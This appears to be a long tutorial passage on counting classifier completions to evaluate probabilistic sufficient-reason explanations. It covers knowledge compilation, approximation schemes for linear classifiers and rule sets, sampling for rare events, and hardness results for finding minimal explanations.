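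Learned weights are rarely whole numbers, but we can multiply them by 10 or 100 and drop any remaining decimals. Shi and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy for a single neuron that reads handwritten digits from 256 black-and-white pixels. When it distinguished 0 from 1, its accuracy on test images was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The table gives an exact count for the rounded classifier, but that count may be inaccurate for the original even when test accuracy is high. The two may classify many inputs near the threshold differently, and most of those inputs may not resemble test images.

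### Compiling a model once and counting many times

The knapsack table can also be read as a decision diagram. Each cell is a node that tests one feature, and its two edges lead to the two cells that the formula adds. Shi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with integer weights has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. If we build the diagram before fixing any features, we can reuse it for every partial instance.

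This is an example of *knowledge compilation*, which translates a model into a form that allows fast counting. The translation may take a lot of computation, but we do it only once, so it is worthwhile when we have many questions about the same model. Explaining even one decision may require comparing the shares of hundreds of feature sets. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) lists other uses. For instance, if the OBDDs of two classifiers use the same feature order, we can combine them and count the inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

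Chan and Darwiche compile naive Bayes classifiers. These estimate the probability of a class from the features, on the assumption that the features are independent of each other within each class, and output 1 if the probability reaches a threshold. On a logarithmic scale, each feature value adds a fixed amount of evidence for or against the class:

```
score = prior log-odds + sum over features of log( Pr(value | class) / Pr(value | not class) )
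```

With yes/no features, this is a linear classifier with real-valued weights. Because these weights need not be small whole numbers, the algorithm merges nodes differently. After it has set the first k features, the rest of the classification depends only on the running score, so two running scores can share a node if every setting of the remaining features gives both the same classification.

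This bounds the diagram's size. At most 2^k paths reach depth k, so there are at most 2^k nodes at that depth. The remaining n − k features have 2^(n−k) combinations, which switch from negative to positive one by one as the running score rises, so at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different classifiers can remain. The smaller of these two limits is largest halfway down, so the diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. For 100 features, that is about 10^15 nodes, far fewer than the 10^30 inputs but still too many to be practical. Chan and Darwiche put the practical limit of this guarantee at about 50 features.

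Diagrams for real data were much smaller. The table gives some of the sizes that Chan and Darwiche report for classifiers trained on public datasets. Many of the features have more than two values, so nine features can produce a billion inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Guaranteed limit on nodes | Nodes in smallest diagram found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
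| breast cancer | 9 | 10^9 | 21,117 | 4,405 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10^10 | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| chess endgames | 36 | 10^11 | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| mushroom | 22 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 43,638 |

These are the best results from about 100 feature orders per classifier, but the worst order made a diagram only about twice as large. Building a diagram with 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds.

The diagrams for random classifiers did not shrink in this way. With the features in a good order, they averaged 51 nodes for 10 features, 1,531 for 20 and 50,100 for 30. Each ten additional features multiplied the size by about 30, close to the factor of 32 that the bound predicts. So the diagrams for real data are small largely because of regularities in the data. Chan and Darwiche point to probability tables full of zeros and ones, as in the mushroom classifier.

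Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, trained another classifier on the votes data to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes on 16 issues. Its OBDD has 630 nodes, and it classifies 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records as Republican. The baseline share for a member classified as Republican is therefore 49.2%.

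The same paper proves that no algorithm can compile every naive Bayes classifier into such a diagram in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof shows how to use such an algorithm to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. We build a classifier that adds the i-th number to the score if feature i is 1, subtracts it if feature i is 0, and outputs 1 if the score is above 0. An equal split exists exactly when some input has a score of 0. Flipping all features of an input reverses the sign of its score, so exactly half of the inputs are positive if there is no equal split, and fewer than half if there is one. If we could compile the classifier and count its positive inputs in polynomial time, we could therefore decide whether an equal split exists in polynomial time.

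Shih and colleagues also compile *latent-tree* classifiers, in which hidden variables between the class and the features let related features depend on each other. For yes/no features, they guarantee a size on the order of 2^(3n/4) nodes, a weaker bound than for naive Bayes. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends compilation to Bayesian network classifiers more generally, also with guarantees on time and size.

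### Compiling binarised neural networks

In a neural network with 0/1 inputs whose neurons output only 0 or 1, every neuron is a linear classifier. Shi and colleagues use this to compile whole networks. They first turn each neuron into a small circuit and connect the circuits as the neurons are connected. The combined circuit computes the network's output but does not yet allow fast counting, because neurons in the same layer depend on overlapping sets of pixels, so an AND gate that combines them is not decomposable.

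They then rebuild the circuit gate by gate as a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD), a type of d-DNNF that includes OBDDs and can be exponentially smaller than them. Combining two SDDs with an AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a single step is fast. But each step's output is an input to the next, so the sizes can multiply and the final circuit can be exponentially large.

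The test case was a small network for 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits. It applies a 3 × 3 filter and then a 2 × 2 filter, and passes the resulting 3 × 3 grid to a single neuron. There are 2^256 possible images, about 10^77.

| Task | Accuracy | SDD nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

The two networks for telling 1 from 2 have the same architecture and differ only in the random numbers used to start training, yet one circuit has six times as many nodes as the other, so a network's size is a poor guide to the size of its circuit. The circuits are also smaller because the networks ignore some pixels, many of them at the right and bottom edges, where the filters do not reach.

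With these circuits, Shi and colleagues could compute averages over all 2^256 images. For each k, they counted the images whose classification can be changed by flipping k pixels but no fewer. The average minimum was 11.77 flips for the first network and 3.62 for the second, although the two had similar accuracy. On actual test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. Nearly all of the 2^256 images look like random noise, so the averages over all images are a poor guide to robustness on digits.

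The OBDD for the single neuron with 256 inputs grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and at five digits all ten attempts to compile it ran out of memory. *BDD4BNN* (2021) also uses decision diagrams for quantitative questions about binarised networks.

Circuit size also limits counting programs that run directly on the model. Practical exact counters fix one variable after another, split the problem whenever it falls into independent parts, and store results for reuse. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* explains that a record of such a run is a circuit, an FBDD with additional decomposable AND gates, and that recording it slows the program by only a constant factor. So if every circuit of this type for some model is huge, every counter of this type must be slow on that model.

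### Narrow connections between features

Counting is also fast if the features interact only locally. Suppose a classifier takes a row of 100 binary features and outputs 1 when no two neighbours are both 1. We can go along the row keeping only two counts, the number of valid beginnings that end in 0 and the number that end in 1. A 0 can follow either digit, but a 1 can only follow a 0. After 99 updates, the two counts add up to about 9.3 × 10^20 positive inputs.

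This idea extends to requirements with small *treewidth*. To define treewidth, we draw a point for each feature and join two points if some requirement mentions both features. We then cover the graph with overlapping groups of points, arranged as a tree, so that every joined pair lies in some group and the groups containing any given feature form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, minimised over all such arrangements. In the example, each group holds two neighbours, so the treewidth is 1. To count, we keep one number for each combination of values within a group. With treewidth w, there are at most 2^(w+1) numbers per group, so the running time grows exponentially with w but only linearly with the number of groups.

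A linear classifier's only requirement is its inequality, which mentions every feature and so connects every pair of points, giving a treewidth of n − 1. We can avoid this large treewidth by adding the features one at a time and introducing the running sum as an extra quantity. Neighbouring steps then share only the running sum, so each step needs one number for each value the sum can take. This is the knapsack table again, and its width is the number of possible values of the sum.

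Chan and Darwiche named bounds based on treewidth as a goal for future work on general Bayesian networks. Low treewidth in the network alone cannot guarantee that counting is easy. A naive Bayes network links a class variable separately to each feature, so its treewidth is 1, the lowest possible for a network with any links. This makes it easy to compute the probability of the class for one input, but counting the inputs whose probability passes the threshold is still hard, because whether an input passes depends on all its features together.

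## How closely can the count be estimated?

If exact counting takes too long, we can estimate the count. How hard this is depends on how we measure the error. *Additive error* is the difference between the estimated and true shares of completions that are counted. If it is at most 0.01, the estimate for a true share of 0.30 lies between 0.29 and 0.31. *Relative error* is the difference between the estimated and true counts, as a percentage of the true count. If it is at most 1%, the estimate for a true count of 5,000 lies between 4,950 and 5,050. The two standards are about equally strict for shares near 1/2, but for a share of one in a billion, an estimate of 0 has an additive error of a billionth and a relative error of 100%.

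### Sampling gives a small additive error for any model

To estimate the preserving share, we set each open feature by a fair coin toss, run the classifier on the result, and note whether it keeps the prediction. We repeat this M times and report the fraction of completions that did. Each random completion keeps the prediction with a probability equal to the preserving share, so this is like tossing a biased coin M times to measure its bias. Subercaseaux and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often such a fraction is far from the true value:

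```
Pr( |estimate − share| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t²M)
```

Let γ be the risk of a larger error that we are willing to accept. The right-hand side is at most γ when exp(2t²M) is at least 2/γ. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

```
M ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2t²)
```

For t = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002, so 18,445 samples are enough. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for 20 open features and for 20 million. It also works for both neural networks and linear classifiers, as long as we can run the model.

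Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples. With 52,984 samples for each of 1,000 feature sets, all 1,000 estimates are within 0.01 of the truth with a probability of at least 95%. But making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. To get the exact count for 100 open features, we would need an error below half a completion, or t = 2^−101. The formula then gives about 10^61 samples, although there are only about 10^30 completions to list. Subercaseaux and colleagues likewise write that the hardness of computing the share concerns arbitrarily high precision.

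We can also estimate the global share by sampling. We draw a random input x, draw a random completion that agrees with x on the fixed features, and check whether the two get the same prediction.

### Sampling misses rare changes

Suppose 1 completion in 2^40 changes the output. The chance that a sample of 18,445 contains such a completion is about 1 in 60 million, so the estimated preserving share will almost certainly be exactly 1. This estimate is well within the promised 0.01 of the true share, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the fixed features are a sufficient reason.

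If a sample of this size contains no changes, we can report with 95% confidence that the changing share is below roughly 1 in 6,200, because a larger share would produce at least one change in more than 95% of such samples. This bound is much tighter than 0.01, but we still can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 2^40 or from zero. At a rate of 1 in 2^40, we would need about a trillion samples on average to find one change, which would take 13 days at a million runs per second. At a rate of 1 in 2^60, it would take over 36,000 years.

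To measure rare changes, we need a small relative error. A *fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme* (FPRAS) is an algorithm that reaches any chosen relative error ε with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Plain sampling is not an FPRAS, because the number of samples it needs grows with one over the share of completions being counted, and that share can be as small as 1/2^k with k open features.

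### Linear classifiers have a scheme that needs no randomness

The knapsack table counts a linear classifier's completions exactly, but it has one column for each capacity, so weights with 30 digits can require 10^32 columns.

Keeping only some of the capacities and rounding the others fails because a tiny change in capacity can have a large effect on the count, as Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010) point out in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*. For example, if there are 100 items of size 10^30, a capacity of 50 × 10^30 has room for any selection of up to 50 items, which is about 54% of all selections. Reducing the capacity by 1 excludes the selections with exactly 50 items and leaves 46%.

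They solve this by exchanging the roles of capacity and count. Let T(i, q) be the smallest capacity that has room for at least q selections from the first i items. The table below shows T(4, q) for the earlier example, which had items of sizes 1, 3, 2 and 1 and a capacity of 3.

| Number of selections q | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest capacity T(4, q) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

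The largest q that needs a capacity of at most 3 is 8, the number of positive completions. To compute a row from the one before it, we divide the q selections into a fraction α that leave out item i and the rest that include it. Both groups must fit, and we choose the α that needs the least capacity:

```
T(i, q) = min over α of  max{ T(i − 1, αq),  T(i − 1, (1 − α)q) + aᵢ }
```

We can drop most of this table's columns, because rounding q changes only the count, where we have accepted a small relative error. Stefankovic and colleagues keep only the values 1, Q, Q², Q³ and so on, with Q = 1 + ε/(n + 1). Rounding introduces an error of at most a factor of Q for each of the n items, and reading off the answer introduces at most one more, so the total error is at most a factor of Q^(n+1), which is below e^ε, or about 1 + ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the table has about 700,000 columns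 instead of 10^32.

Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010) independently found another method, in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*. Like Chan and Darwiche, they build a decision diagram whose nodes represent running sums. But they merge neighbouring sums more freely, whenever the fractions of continuations that fit differ by no more than a small factor. They need these fractions to merge a layer, so they work backwards from the last feature. The diagram stays small, and averaging upwards from its outputs gives the estimate.

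The two teams published a joint paper in 2011. Jin, Park and Saha (2026) review the work since then in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the 2010 methods take time proportional to n³/ε. Jin and colleagues reduce this to n^2.4/ε^1.4, and a randomised algorithm from 2025 takes n^1.5/ε².

These schemes work for both labels, because the negative completions of a linear classifier are the positive completions of another linear classifier whose weights have the opposite signs. We can therefore estimate the preserving count and the changing count separately, each to within 1%, even if only one completion in 2^40 changes the output. Barceló and colleagues note that CountCompletions for linear classifiers has an FPRAS and that the randomness isn't necessary.

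### The Karp–Luby method for rule sets

Many classifiers are lists of rules, such as a fraud detector that flags a payment if at least one rule matches it. Each rule is a set of conditions that must all hold. Logicians call such a list a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, or *DNF*.

After fixing some features, we delete every rule that contradicts a fixed value and remove the conditions that the fixed values already meet. If k features are open and a rule has w conditions left, exactly 2^(k−w) completions match it. The sum S of these counts over all rules is too high if any completion matches more than one rule.

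Karp and Luby showed in 1983 how to correct for the overlap by sampling. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026) describe the method in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*:

1. Pick a rule at random, with a probability proportional to the number of completions that match it.
2. Set its features so that it matches, and set all other open features by coin toss.
3. Count how many rules match the resulting completion. This number L is at least 1, because the chosen rule matches.
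4. Record 1/L.
5. Repeat, average the recorded values and multiply the average by S.

A completion that matches L rules can be drawn through any of them, so it is L times as likely to be drawn as a completion that matches only one. Recording 1/L for each draw cancels this difference exactly. Each positive completion therefore contributes 1/S to the expected average, and multiplying that average by S gives the number of positive completions.

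For example, suppose the rules are "p and q" and "q and r". Each matches two of the eight inputs, so S = 4. The input (1, 1, 1) matches both rules, so it comes up half the time and has a recorded value of 1/2. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) each come up a quarter of the time and have a value of 1. The expected average is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, and 3/4 × 4 = 3, which is the correct count.

The method handles rare outcomes because it never draws a negative completion. Suppose there are 20 rules with 40 conditions each. At most 20 in 2^40 completions are positive, so coin tosses would almost never produce one. But 1/L is always at least 1/20, so its average is too. Estimating that average to within 0.005 therefore ensures a relative error of at most 10%, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 73,778 samples are enough to do this with 95% confidence.

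Karp, Luby and Madras avoid checking all 20 rules for every sample by checking randomly chosen rules until one matches. If L of the m rules match the sample, this takes m/L checks on average, so the number of checks divided by m gives an estimate of 1/L. *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) gives the total number of checks as 8(1 + ε)m ln(2/γ)/ε². That is about 65,000 in the example, compared with almost 1.5 million if we check every rule for every sample. Burkhardt and colleagues speed this up further, and their program estimated counts for generated formulas with 100 million variables in under seven hours.

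### For rule sets, one count is easier than the other

The preserving share and the changing share add up to 1, so an additive error in one is the same additive error in the other. However, a small relative error in one can be a large relative error in the other. If the preserving share is estimated at 0.999, to within 1%, the changing share could be anything from 0 to about 0.011. Meel, Shrotri and Vardi (2017) write in *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* that approximation to within a relative error "is not closed under complementation".

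A rule set's negative completions are the solutions of the negated formula, which is a list of requirements called a *conjunctive normal form* (*CNF*) formula. The Karp–Luby method doesn't work for CNF formulas, and no FPRAS exists for counting their solutions unless NP = RP.

*RP* is the class of yes/no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm always returns no when the correct answer is no, and returns yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes. If NP = RP, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few complexity theorists believe.

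Suppose we had an FPRAS for CNF counts. If no assignment meets all the requirements, the true count is 0, and the only estimate within 10% of 0 is 0 itself. If the count is at least 1, the estimate must be at least 0.9. We could therefore use the FPRAS to decide, with high probability, whether a solution exists. We could also use it to find a solution by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing a value for which the estimated count is positive. To rule out a false yes, we answer yes only if the finished assignment meets every requirement. This would be an RP algorithm for a problem to which every problem in NP reduces.

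In the fraud example, the label 1 means "flagged". For a flagged payment, the preserving count is the DNF count, so we can estimate it to any relative error. The changing count is the number of payments with the same fixed facts that would not have been flagged. This is the CNF count, which we can't estimate reliably when it is small. For a payment that was not flagged, the preserving count is the CNF count and the changing count is the DNF count, so we can estimate the changing count well even if only one completion in 2^40 would be flagged.

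The difference matters only when the CNF count is a tiny part of the total. If 1% of completions match no rule, plain sampling can estimate their share to within 10% of its value with 1.84 million samples.

### Neural networks have no such scheme unless NP = RP

The same argument applies to neural networks, because they can check whether an input meets any list of requirements. Barceló and colleagues build logic gates from neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes 1 − x gives "not x", and a neuron that adds n inputs and subtracts n − 1 is an AND gate, because it outputs 1 when they are all 1 and 0 otherwise. Every other gate can be built from these two, so we can turn any list of requirements into a network of similar size that outputs 1 on exactly the solutions. An FPRAS for the network's positive completions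 would therefore imply NP = RP. We can build a network with the opposite outputs just as easily, so the negative completions are equally hard to estimate.

A majority vote among many decision trees has the same problem. We can write each of m requirements as a small tree and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority then votes 1 only if all m requirements hold.

*Relating counting complexity to non-uniform probability measures* (2017) states the converse, that if NP = RP, every problem in #P has an FPRAS. An FPRAS for neural networks therefore exists exactly when NP = RP. Both directions concern the worst case, and counting may be easier for a trained network than for one built from an awkward list of requirements.

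The table summarises which counts we can estimate to any relative error in polynomial time.

| Model | Positive completions | Negative completions |
|---|---|---|
| FBDD or decision tree | yes (exactly) | yes (exactly) |
| Linear classifier | yes, without randomness | yes, without randomness |
| DNF rule set | yes, with randomness | not unless NP = RP |
| Majority vote of many trees | not unless NP = RP | not unless NP = RP |
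| Neural network | not unless NP = RP | not unless NP = RP |

### Counting one random cell

When no polynomial-time scheme exists, we can use a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. SAT solvers take exponential time on some formulas but are fast on many that come up in practice. They find solutions one at a time, so listing 2^60 changing completions would still take too long. A hashing-based counter such as ApproxMC has the solver list only a small random part of them.

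The random part comes from *parity constraints*. To make one, we toss a coin for every open feature to decide whether to include it, and a last coin to decide whether the number of 1s among the included features must be odd or even. Any given completion satisfies such a constraint with a probability of 1/2. With r constraints, the completions fall into 2^r groups, called cells, one for each combination of odd and even. As Meel and colleagues describe it, ApproxMC then works in four steps:

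1. Choose a number of constraints and ask the SAT solver to list the solutions in one cell, stopping if there are more than a set limit.
2. Search for a number of constraints that makes the cell small enough to list completely.
3. Multiply the number of solutions in the cell by the number of cells.
4. Repeat with new random constraints and report the median of the results.

Suppose 100 features are open and 1 completion in 2^40 changes the output, so 2^60 completions change it. With 51 constraints, a cell contains 2^9 = 512 of them on average. If the solver finds 530, the estimate is 530 × 2^51, which is 3.5% too high.

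One cell is enough because the constraints spread solutions evenly. For any two solutions, whether one lands in the cell is independent of whether the other does, so the variance of the number of solutions in the cell is no larger than its mean. If the mean is 400, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a given set of constraints produces an error above 10% at most a quarter of the time. The median of nine such runs is off by more than 10% only if at least five of the nine are, which happens less than 5% of the time.

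The second version of ApproxMC needs a number of solver calls that grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Meel and colleagues reported in 2017 that these counters could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Each call still requires solving an NP-hard problem and may take very long, so this doesn't contradict the impossibility result. To use the method on a trained model, we also have to write the model as a formula, and how well this works is a separate question.

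Hashing does not require a solver for rule sets. Given a single rule, the parity constraints are a system of linear equations whose solutions we can list by Gaussian elimination. Hashing therefore gives a second FPRAS for DNF counts.

### Estimating rare events by running the model

If a model is too large to write as a formula but we can still run it, we can use methods that statisticians developed for rare events such as equipment failures. Two of these methods are easy to illustrate on a linear classifier with 100 open features whose output changes only if at most 16 of those features are 1. Binomial coefficients give the exact share of completions that change the output, about 1.3 × 10^−12.

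*Importance sampling* makes changes more common and then corrects for it. Instead of fair coins, we use coins that give a 1 only 16% of the time, so more than half of the samples change the output. Each of them counts for the ratio between its probability under fair coins and its probability under the biased ones. For a sample with exactly 16 ones, this ratio is

```
(0.5/0.16)^16 × (0.5/0.84)^84 ≈ 9.8 × 10^−12
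```

Samples that don't change the output count as 0, and the average of all these values is an unbiased estimate of the changing share. The method works here because we know how to bias the coins, but for a neural network we may not know which inputs change the output.

*Multilevel splitting* approaches the rare event in stages. It requires a score that measures how close a completion is to changing the output, and in the example we can use the number of 0s. We start with 1,000 random completions and keep the half with the highest scores. We copy these to get back to 1,000, then change some features of the copies at random, rejecting any change that puts a completion below the current cut-off. Then we repeat. The probability of the rare event is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. In the example, about 40 stages with a survival rate of 1/2 are enough, since 2^−40 is about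 10^−12. This requires tens of thousands of completions plus the random moves, rather than about a trillion samples.

Splitting helps only if the score reflects how close a completion is to the rare event. If a network changes its output only for one particular combination of 40 features, and partial matches don't affect its score, the completions that survive are no closer to that combination than the others, so splitting does no better than random sampling.

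Wu and Hilton (2024) study a similar problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a language model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular rare one when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They point out that importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the token, so it is at least as hard as searching for them.

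They instead examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, records the activations for n random inputs and splits each into two parts, one in a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million artificial activations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did. The method treats the two parts as independent.

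In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned 0. QLD tended to overestimate. It transforms the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

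Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations instead. When they weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Splitting is unbiased in its ideal form, but here it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so its accuracy depends on how good that fit is.

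None of these methods guarantees a bound on the relative error for a language model. The researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Wu and Hilton also used the true probabilities to recalibrate the estimates before scoring them, partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of 0. Parulekar and Liu designed a measure that stays finite, so that they could score estimates of 0 without recalibration.

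### Does easy sampling make the hardness irrelevant?

The #P-completeness of CountCompletions may have no practical importance. Someone who wants to know how far a few facts explain a decision doesn't need a 30-digit count, and 18,445 runs of the classifier give the share of completions that preserve the decision to within one percentage point. Subercaseaux and colleagues similarly argue that a bank customer who wants an explanation that holds for 95% of applicants with the same profile would hardly care if the true figure were 94.9997%.

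Small differences matter when a fixed threshold decides what counts as an explanation. Suppose a δ-sufficient reason must preserve the classifier's output in a share of at least 0.95 of completions. If the true share is 0.9501, we need an error below 0.0001, which takes about 184 million samples. If the share differs from 0.95 by only a few completions out of 2^100, sampling can't determine whether it meets the threshold.

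This problem comes mostly from our choice of an exact threshold, since nobody has a reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.9501. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid it by drawing the threshold at random from a small interval around δ before they search for an explanation. If the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.96, the chance that the threshold falls within 0.0001 of a given share is at most 1%. However, two people with identical cases may get different explanations, unless the bank draws the threshold once and keeps it. The bank can also leave a margin. To promise 95%, it can require an estimate of at least 96% with an error of at most one point.

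Rare changes are a better reason to care about hardness. If one completion in a million changes the output, that makes no difference to someone who wants to understand a single decision. But a system that makes 100 million decisions with errors at that rate will make about 100 errors, and a sample of 18,445 will probably contain none. Rare changes also matter when someone claims that certain features guarantee the output, because the claim is false if even one completion changes it.

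However, this reply depends on the count being hard to approximate, not on #P-completeness. Exact counting is #P-complete for both linear classifiers and neural networks, but for linear classifiers we can estimate the number of completions that change the output to within 1% in polynomial time, however few there are. We can't do this for neural networks in general unless NP = RP.

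## Can counts be used to find short explanations?

People can only use an explanation if it is short, so we want a *minimum* δ-sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of fixed features whose preserving share reaches a chosen level δ, such as 0.95. A weaker goal is a *subset-minimal* δ-sufficient reason, where removing one or more features always brings the share below δ.

In the five-feature example, fixing features 3 and 4 gives a share of exactly 1/2, while fixing feature 3 alone gives 7/16, feature 4 alone gives 5/16, and no features gives 1/4. The set {3, 4} is therefore subset-minimal for δ = 1/2, but it is not a minimum, because fixing feature 1 alone also reaches 1/2.

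### What a small tolerance can save

Subercaseaux and colleagues show how much shorter an explanation can be if we accept a few exceptions. Their example is a linear classifier with 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. Feature 1 has a weight of 1,000, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The input has a 1 in every position.

Every sufficient reason must include feature 1, because the other features add up to only 999, which is below the threshold. It must also include 250 of the others to guarantee reaching the threshold, so the shortest sufficient reason has 251 features. If we fix only feature 1, the prediction changes only when fewer than 250 of the other 999 features equal 1. On average, about 500 of them do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a change is below 10^−54, so the share of completions that preserve the prediction is above 0.999999.

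So one feature explains the output nearly as well as 251. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller for the view that a person probably can't take in more than nine features.

### Evaluating a set and searching for one

To find a minimum δ-sufficient reason, we have to decide which sets to try and compute their shares, and both can be hard. With 100 features there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, so trying them all would take about 200 days even if each share took only a microsecond to compute.

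*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for Boolean circuits, deciding whether some δ-sufficient reason has at most k features is complete for the class *NP^PP* for every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Boolean circuits are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and neural networks can imitate them. *NP^PP* is the class of questions that NP would contain if its checking programs had an oracle for PP.

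The NP half corresponds to searching for a set of features, which is the certificate for a "yes" answer. The PP half corresponds to checking that certificate, which means deciding whether a large enough fraction of completions keeps the prediction. At δ = 1 the check is easier because it is a coNP problem.

Sampling removes most of the difficulty of the PP half. Wäldchen and colleagues define a version of the problem with a gap γ, in which the answer must be "yes" if some set of at most k features has a share of at least δ, and "no" if every such set has a share below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. For γ = 0.01, about 22,000 samples are enough to classify a given set correctly with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the test makes errors rarer.

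The search remains hard even with the gap. Returning all d features is always valid, and that answer is at most d times as large as the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0, unless P = NP. For 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500, so the theorem rules out even very weak guarantees.

The proof turns choosing features into choosing a solution to a logical problem. Given a list of requirements on 20 variables, it replaces each variable with an AND of nine new features and then adds a million further features. The circuit outputs 1 if the requirements hold or if all million extra features are 1. Every feature of the input to be explained is 1, so the circuit outputs 1 for that input.

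Fixing a variable's nine features at 1 makes the variable true, while leaving them open makes it false with probability 511/512. Choosing which groups of nine to fix therefore amounts to choosing values for the variables.

- If some assignment meets all the requirements, we fix the groups of its true variables. This takes at most 180 features and gives a share of at least 1 − 20/512, about 96%.
- If no assignment meets them, the output is 1 only when all million extra features are 1. A share of 95% then requires us to fix every one of them.

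An algorithm that could tell 180 from a million would decide whether the requirements can be met together, which is NP-hard in general.

### Decision trees are easy to count on but hard to search

For a decision tree, we can compute any share exactly by going through the leaves, so the only remaining task is to search for a short explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that this search is hard by itself. For every fixed δ above 0, including δ = 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason for a tree unless P = NP.

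Subset-minimal sets are easy to find when δ = 1. We start with all features fixed and go through them one at a time, releasing each one if the remaining set is still sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so if no single feature can be released, no group of features can be released either.

This procedure can get stuck when δ is below 1. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features and the input (1, 1, 1). The classifier outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise.

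| Features fixed at 1 | Completions | Preserving count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 5/8, releasing any one of the three features lowers the share to 1/2, so the procedure stops with all three fixed, even though fixing no features also reaches 5/8.

Arenas and colleagues prove that no other polynomial-time method finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons for trees either, unless P = NP. Their proof starts with a list of requirements and values for some of the variables. The problem is to decide whether we can withdraw some of these values without lowering the expected number of requirements that a random completion meets, which is NP-hard even if each requirement mentions at most two variables. They then build a tree whose share of positive completions equals the expected fraction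 of requirements met, so withdrawing values corresponds to releasing features. The proof treats δ as part of the input, and the paper leaves open whether finding these reasons stays hard for a fixed δ.

Settling for an approximately smallest set does not help in the worst case, as Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows. For every ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases for trees with n features:

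- some set of at most n^ε features has a share of at least 1 − ε;
- no set of fewer than n − n^ε features has a share of even ε.

For example, with 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, ten features reach a share of 3/4 in one case, while in the other no set of fewer than 9,990 features reaches 1/4.

This result assumes that no algorithm can decide in *quasi-polynomial* time whether a list of requirements can be met, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. The proof needs this assumption because of the size of its trees. A small tree can't check a whole list of requirements, so Kozachinskiy's tree uses open features to pick one requirement at random and tests only that one. This produces only a tiny difference in share between good and bad lists, so he amplifies it by running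 many copies of the tree one after another on separate features. The combined tree has quasi-polynomial size.

### Trees with fast searches

Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree that avoid the worst case. One kind has a small *split number*. For each node, we list the features that the tree tests both below that node and elsewhere. The split number is the length of the longest such list. The tree for the five-feature classifier has a split number of 3, because features 2, 4 and 5 appear on both sides of the test of feature 3.

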